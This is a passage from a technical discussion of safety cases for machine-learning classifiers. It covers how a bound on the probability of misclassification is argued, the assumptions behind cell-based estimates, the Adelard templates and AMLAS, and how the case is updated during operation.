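| Block | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | "Accurate enough" becomes "mislabels at most 2% of fruit" |
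| Substitution | Replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something equivalent | A claim about this checkout becomes one about an identical checkout in a test shop |
| Decomposition | Divides a claim into parts | Separate claims cover loose fruit and bagged fruit |
| Calculation or proof | Works out a value from other values | The overall error rate follows from the rate for each fruit and how often customers bring it |
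| Evidence incorporation | Ties evidence to the claim it directly supports | A record of 5,000 labelled test fruits supports an error rate |

Each block also needs a side-claim to justify the step. For the decomposition, the side-claim is that customers bring only loose and bagged fruit. If the shop also sells fruit in nets, both sub-claims could be true and the checkout could still be too inaccurate. Bloomfield and colleagues often omit side-claims from their diagrams to save space, but they warn that in a real application developers would have to state and justify them.

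### From a safe system to a bound on the pmi

In outline, the published template leads from the whole system to the classifier through these claims:

1. The system is acceptably safe.
2. The system satisfies all its safety requirements.
3. The object detector is reliable enough to meet the requirements that depend on it.
4. The detector classifies objects reliably enough.
5. The pmi is below the required bound $P_{req}$ with confidence $1-\alpha$.

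The cell-based argument substitutes "satisfies all its safety requirements" for "acceptably safe". Bloomfield and colleagues justify this kind of substitution with a side-claim that the requirements are well-defined, complete and valid. Here, the hazard analysis, principles such as ALARP and the fault tree that sets $P_{req}$ support that side-claim.

With $\alpha = 0.025$, the final claim holds if the 97.5% upper bound from the cell-based model lies below $P_{req}$. The confidence level covers only the uncertainty that the model's variance formula calculates, not doubts about the hazard analysis, the dataset or the formula itself.

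In his 2021 slides, Zhao calls the argument complete "vertically", because it runs without a break from the top claim to the evidence, but incomplete "horizontally", because many claims beside this path have no supporting argument.

### What else a detector has to do

Dong and colleagues divide object detection into labelling, location, timing and tracking, but develop the argument only for labelling. According to Zhao, each of the other functions would need its own reliability model.

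The other functions also need a share of the tolerable risk. The invented allocation for the underwater vehicle allows the detector to mislabel about one object in 300. If all four functions had to share this allowance equally, the pmi would have to be below 0.00085, or about one error in 1,200 objects.

The decomposition depends on a side-claim that the four functions cover every dangerous failure. An example in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) shows why this needs checking. A traffic-sign detector first draws boxes around objects and then labels the contents. Confusing a 30 mph sign with a 60 mph sign is a labelling error. Locating a sign wrongly could make a car on a motorway stop for a sign that applies only to the exit. But the detector can also miss a stop sign, so that the car enters a junction at speed.

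A missed sign has neither a wrong label nor a misplaced box, so the developer has to decide whether to count it as a failure of location or of timing. Otherwise, no claim may cover it. False detections, where the detector reports an object that is not there, raise the same problem.

### What counts as an input and as a failure

Zhao and colleagues use one input per object, the image in which the object first becomes large enough in the camera's view. This rule fits a fault tree that counts encounters with assets.

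The size threshold affects both the error rate and the time left to react. Suppose the vehicle travels at 0.5 metres per second and must stay at least 2 metres from an asset. If the asset reaches the threshold size in the image at 6 metres, the vehicle has 8 seconds before it comes too close. Doubling the required width in pixels halves the distance to 3 metres, which leaves 2 seconds. The larger image is probably easier to classify, so a developer could lower the pmi by raising the threshold, but this would weaken the timing claim.

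The assessor also has to measure the object's size independently of the detector. If the detector's boxes determined which image counts, an object it never found would be left out of the calculation. In a simulator, the assessor can take the size from the known positions of the object and the camera.

The claim counts only misclassifications that affect safety. With six objects there are 30 ways to mistake one for another, and the hazard analysis would have to identify the dangerous ones. If $D(y)$ is the set of dangerous wrong labels for an object whose correct label is $y$, the cell error rate becomes

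$$\lambda_i^{D} = P\big(M(x) \in D(y_i) \mid x \in c_i\big)$$

where $y_i$ is the correct label of cell $c_i$. For multilevel splitting, the assessor would compare the score of the strongest dangerous label with that of the strongest label outside $D(y)$. The rest of the method stays the same.

The published vehicle estimates do not appear to use these definitions.

| | Claim in the template | Underwater vehicle | Ground robot |
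|---|---|---|---|
| Input | First sufficiently large image of each object | Single-label images from simulated missions; no reported restriction to first images | Camera images; no reported selection of first images |
| Failure | Misclassification that affects safety | Misclassification in general | Misclassification in general |
| Required bound | $P_{req}$ | No value | No value |

Using all images probably makes the estimate too low, while counting harmless errors makes it too high as a measure of dangerous errors. Neither study gives the size of these effects, so it is unclear whether they cancel out.

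The amount of evidence also depends on whether each image or each encounter counts as an input. Suppose a vehicle meets six objects on each of 20 missions and takes 50 images of each object, all of which it labels correctly. If the 6,000 images were independent, they would support an error rate below 0.05% with 95% confidence. The 120 encounters support only a rate below 2.5% at the same confidence, even if the encounters are independent.

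### An argument for each estimation step

Below the claim about the pmi, the template has a sub-argument for each step of the cell-based model.

To justify the partition, the developer has to show that every cell or norm ball has one correct label. For this, the case studies rely on the estimated separation distance $r$, which tends to be too large. For traffic signs, developers could also render the official designs of the two most similar signs at the smallest size the detector must recognise, add realistic blur, and measure how far apart the images are.

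The argument about the operational profile must show that the dataset represents the conditions of use and that the density estimate describes the dataset well. Dong and colleagues used cross-validation to choose a bandwidth for the Siemens data, but this provides evidence only for the density estimate. Cross-validation tests the estimate against other parts of the same dataset, so it can't reveal whether the whole dataset came from the wrong place.

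The error rates depend on correct labels, a realistic distribution of inputs within each region, and an accurate sampling method. The comparison with plain Monte Carlo on the clinical tool supports the sampling method, but it cannot detect wrong labels.

Adding up the results fits the calculation block, whose side-claim is that the formula matches how the assessor chose the regions. A developer who had to justify this side-claim for the image studies might have noticed that the density weights count common inputs twice.

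### Seven assumptions to justify

The published calculations depend on seven assumptions. In a safety case, each would have to become a claim with its own evidence. The proposals in the middle column are examples of such evidence. The vote applies only to cells without labelled data.

| Assumption | What could justify it | Evidence in the case studies |
|---|---|---|
| Every cell or ball has a single correct label | Expert knowledge of the smallest change that alters a label; human checks of decoded images | Distances between differently labelled examples |
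| The dataset is a random sample from the operational profile | A comparison with recordings from use | Simulated missions for the underwater vehicle; no comparison with field data for any system |
| The classifier does better than random guessing in every cell, so its vote gives the correct label | Human labels for a random sample of empty cells | None; test errors above the estimates give reason for doubt |
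| Inputs within a cell or ball are equally likely | Repeated images of the same scene under realistic conditions | None |
| The estimated weights and error rates are independent | A calculation that allows them to vary together | None; a smooth density makes neighbouring weights vary together |
| The total follows a bell curve | Repeated estimates from resampled data | None; more plausible with many regions of similar influence |
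| Errors in the estimated weights and ball error rates are negligible in the image version | Tests of both estimators on problems with known answers | The Monte Carlo check on the clinical tool, for the error rates only |

An assumption does not have to be exactly true if the developer can limit the harm it does. For uniform inputs, there is a simple limit. If no part of a region is more than $c$ times as likely in use as the uniform distribution implies, then

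$$\lambda_{\text{use}} \le c\,\lambda_{\text{uniform}}$$

With $c = 3$, a measured error rate of 0.001 means a true rate of at most 0.003. But uniform sampling almost never produces haze, so for haze $c$ would have to be so large that the limit would be useless. Dong and colleagues consider uniform noise reasonable for very similar inputs, but they accept that a safety case has to justify it for each application.

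The independence assumption matters most when there are many cells. If the errors of $m$ cells all go in the same direction, the standard deviation of the total can be up to $\sqrt{m}$ times the value calculated under independence, or 250 times for the 62,500 cells of the Siemens set. If the published figure of 0.000004 is a standard deviation, the worst case would be 0.001, and the upper bound would rise from 0.0049 to about 0.007.

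Resampling would be a better remedy than assuming the worst case. The method already refits the density to resampled datasets, and the assessor could calculate the whole pmi for each one with the same measured error rates. The spread of the results would reflect how neighbouring weights vary together. It would also show whether the total follows a bell curve.

Neglecting estimator error is less serious when the errors differ randomly from ball to ball, because they increase the spread of the measured rates, which the variance formula for images includes. Errors shared by all the balls are more dangerous. If the sampling method found only half the misclassifications in every ball, the estimated pmi would be half the true value, and the calculated standard deviation would also be halved.

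### The Adelard templates

The Adelard templates, by Bloomfield and colleagues, cover much more of the system than the cell-based argument does. Besides requirements and hazards, they cover a safety monitor, a learned sensor and later changes to the system. The templates and the cell-based argument are not fully independent, since the Adelard report's distribution list includes Alec Banks of Dstl.

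In the sensor template, confidence comes from real and simulated trials and from how the developers built and checked the component, including whether the data were adequate. Dong and colleagues add a detailed calculation of one property, the pmi. If that calculation is wrong, evidence from trials and development could still support confidence in the sensor, so it makes sense for a developer to keep all three.

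The monitor template adds three guards outside the classifier, which deal with the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. For the underwater vehicle, an environmental guard could stop an inspection when the water becomes cloudier than in the dataset. The pmi would then have to cover only the clearer conditions, but the developer would need evidence that the guard works.

Bloomfield and colleagues describe templates as ranging from those like a standard will, where the user only fills in the blanks, to those that supply a structure and leave the difficult thinking to the user. They intend their own templates to support that thinking. The lower part of the cell-based argument could easily be treated as a form to fill in, since a developer can enter a pmi, a bound and a confidence level without examining the side-claims.

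### AMLAS and changing conditions

Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a process for building the safety case of a learned component. Paterson and colleagues describe its latest version, which has six stages:

1. Define the component's role and the limits of the safety claim.
2. Turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the component.
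3. Justify the data for training, validation and testing.
4. Justify the choice of model and the way developers trained it.
5. Verify the model on inputs that it did not see in training.
6. Show that it still meets the system's safety requirements after deployment.

AMLAS uses Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which also breaks down a main claim until evidence supports each part. GSN has separate symbols for assumptions and for the context in which a claim holds. The two notations are similar enough that a developer could translate the cell-based argument into GSN.

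A pmi estimate would fit mainly into the verification stage of AMLAS. The bound $P_{req}$ would come from the component's requirements, and the argument for the operational profile would belong in the data stage. AMLAS would also rule out a probable flaw in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 estimates, the use of training images as test points, because verification inputs must be absent from the training data.

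Paterson and colleagues distinguish safety assurance from claims about reliability or performance. A safety claim always refers to a particular system, its surroundings and its hazards. By this standard, "pmi below 0.003" is not yet a safety claim. Dong and colleagues take the same view when they tie $P_{req}$ to a hazard analysis.

AMLAS has been used more widely than the cell-based argument. Paterson and colleagues report that it has been applied in healthcare, cars and aerospace, and has influenced defence guidance. In 2025, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at York combined it with SACE, the centre's method for whole autonomous systems, and a method for ethical assurance in a broader safety argument called BIG. This wider use does not provide the numerical evidence that a pmi requirement would need.

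In *Arguing Reliability of Machine Learning-based Components* (2025), Hu, Di Sandro and colleagues say that AMLAS has a gap for components whose surroundings change. They define reliability as performance that stays "reasonably unaffected" by changes such as frost or dimmer light, and they propose an extension, AMLAS-r, for arguing before deployment that a component is reliable in this sense.

This is a different property from a low pmi. Suppose that 2% of a robot's images show frosted signs. The detector mislabels 4% of these but only 0.1% of the others. Its pmi is

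$$0.02 \times 0.04 + 0.98 \times 0.001 = 0.00178$$

which would meet a requirement of 0.0034. Yet frost makes errors 40 times as common, so the detector would hardly count as unaffected. A detector that mislabels 10% of signs in all weather is unaffected by frost but would fail the pmi requirement. An operator who cannot predict how often frost will occur needs evidence of both kinds.

### Doubts behind a precise number

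One objection to the cell-based argument is that a precise number can distract readers from weak side-claims. The published MNIST pmi of 0.000474 has three significant digits, but the same network mislabelled 2.35% of the test images. A reader who saw only the estimate and its upper bound would have no reason to suspect so large a difference.

Small doubts about the assumptions can add up. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure of each of the seven assumptions and treats the statistical confidence of 97.5% as a degree of belief. If the bound has no support when any assumption fails, the total doubt could be as high as

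$$7 \times 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.375$$

so the assessor could be only 62.5% confident in the bound. To be 95% confident overall in this worst case, the assessor would have to be about 99.6% sure of each assumption. The real effect may be smaller, because the pmi can still be below the bound when an assumption is false. Bloomfield and colleagues regard a general method for such calculations as a research topic and expect many developers to judge confidence in words.

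Bloomfield and colleagues also recommend looking for "defeaters", reasons to doubt a claim. A rebutting defeater, such as the MNIST test error, is a reason to believe the claim is false. An undercutting defeater, such as the probable use of training images, only weakens the support for a claim. They record defeaters in the diagram and add claims and evidence to answer them. They held two workshops to find defeaters, with participants from the Ministry of Defence and Dstl and experts from the United States and Germany.

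Dong and colleagues answer that their method makes its assumptions explicit, so developers can justify or challenge them for each application. This is an advantage over plain test accuracy, which developers can report without mentioning that it also depends on representative data. However, the list of assumptions omits any error that nobody has recognised as an assumption, such as the double weighting of images. A comparison with direct tests would have exposed that error, so the template could include a sub-claim that the estimate agrees with an independent test.

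The method does not depend on particular estimators, so developers can replace the density estimate or the sampling method when better ones become available. In the image version, a better density estimate could make the weights more accurate, but it would not make an unrepresentative dataset representative or remove the double weighting.

### Updating the case in operation

Dong and colleagues also expect developers to update the case as the system collects data. They suggest re-estimating the operational profile from recordings made in use. If the classifier and the conditions within each cell stay the same, the measured error rates remain valid and only the cell weights have to change.

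In the invented example with three cells, the weights were 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, the error rates 0.002, 0.02 and 0.3, and the pmi 0.0214. If recordings show that the difficult third cell now receives 10% of inputs and the first only 65%, the new estimate is

$$0.65 \times 0.002 + 0.25 \times 0.02 + 0.10 \times 0.3 = 0.0363$$

The operator learns, without retesting the classifier, that the error rate has probably risen by 70%. A test result that gives only the total number of errors could not provide this warning.

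New weights are not enough when the vehicle meets unfamiliar kinds of input. An assessor could cautiously count every input outside the tested regions as an error. For a required pmi of 0.0034, at most 0.34% of inputs could then fall outside those regions, even if the classifier made no errors elsewhere. Retraining the classifier changes its error rates, so the developer would have to measure them again. The change template by Bloomfield and colleagues also requires arguments that the agreed changes and the infrastructure for making them are adequate, and that developers implement and deploy the changes correctly.

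Engineers can use recordings from operation both to update the estimate and to test it, as long as someone labels a random sample of encounters. If the sample contains clearly more errors than the pmi predicts, the operator should withdraw the claim until engineers have found the cause.
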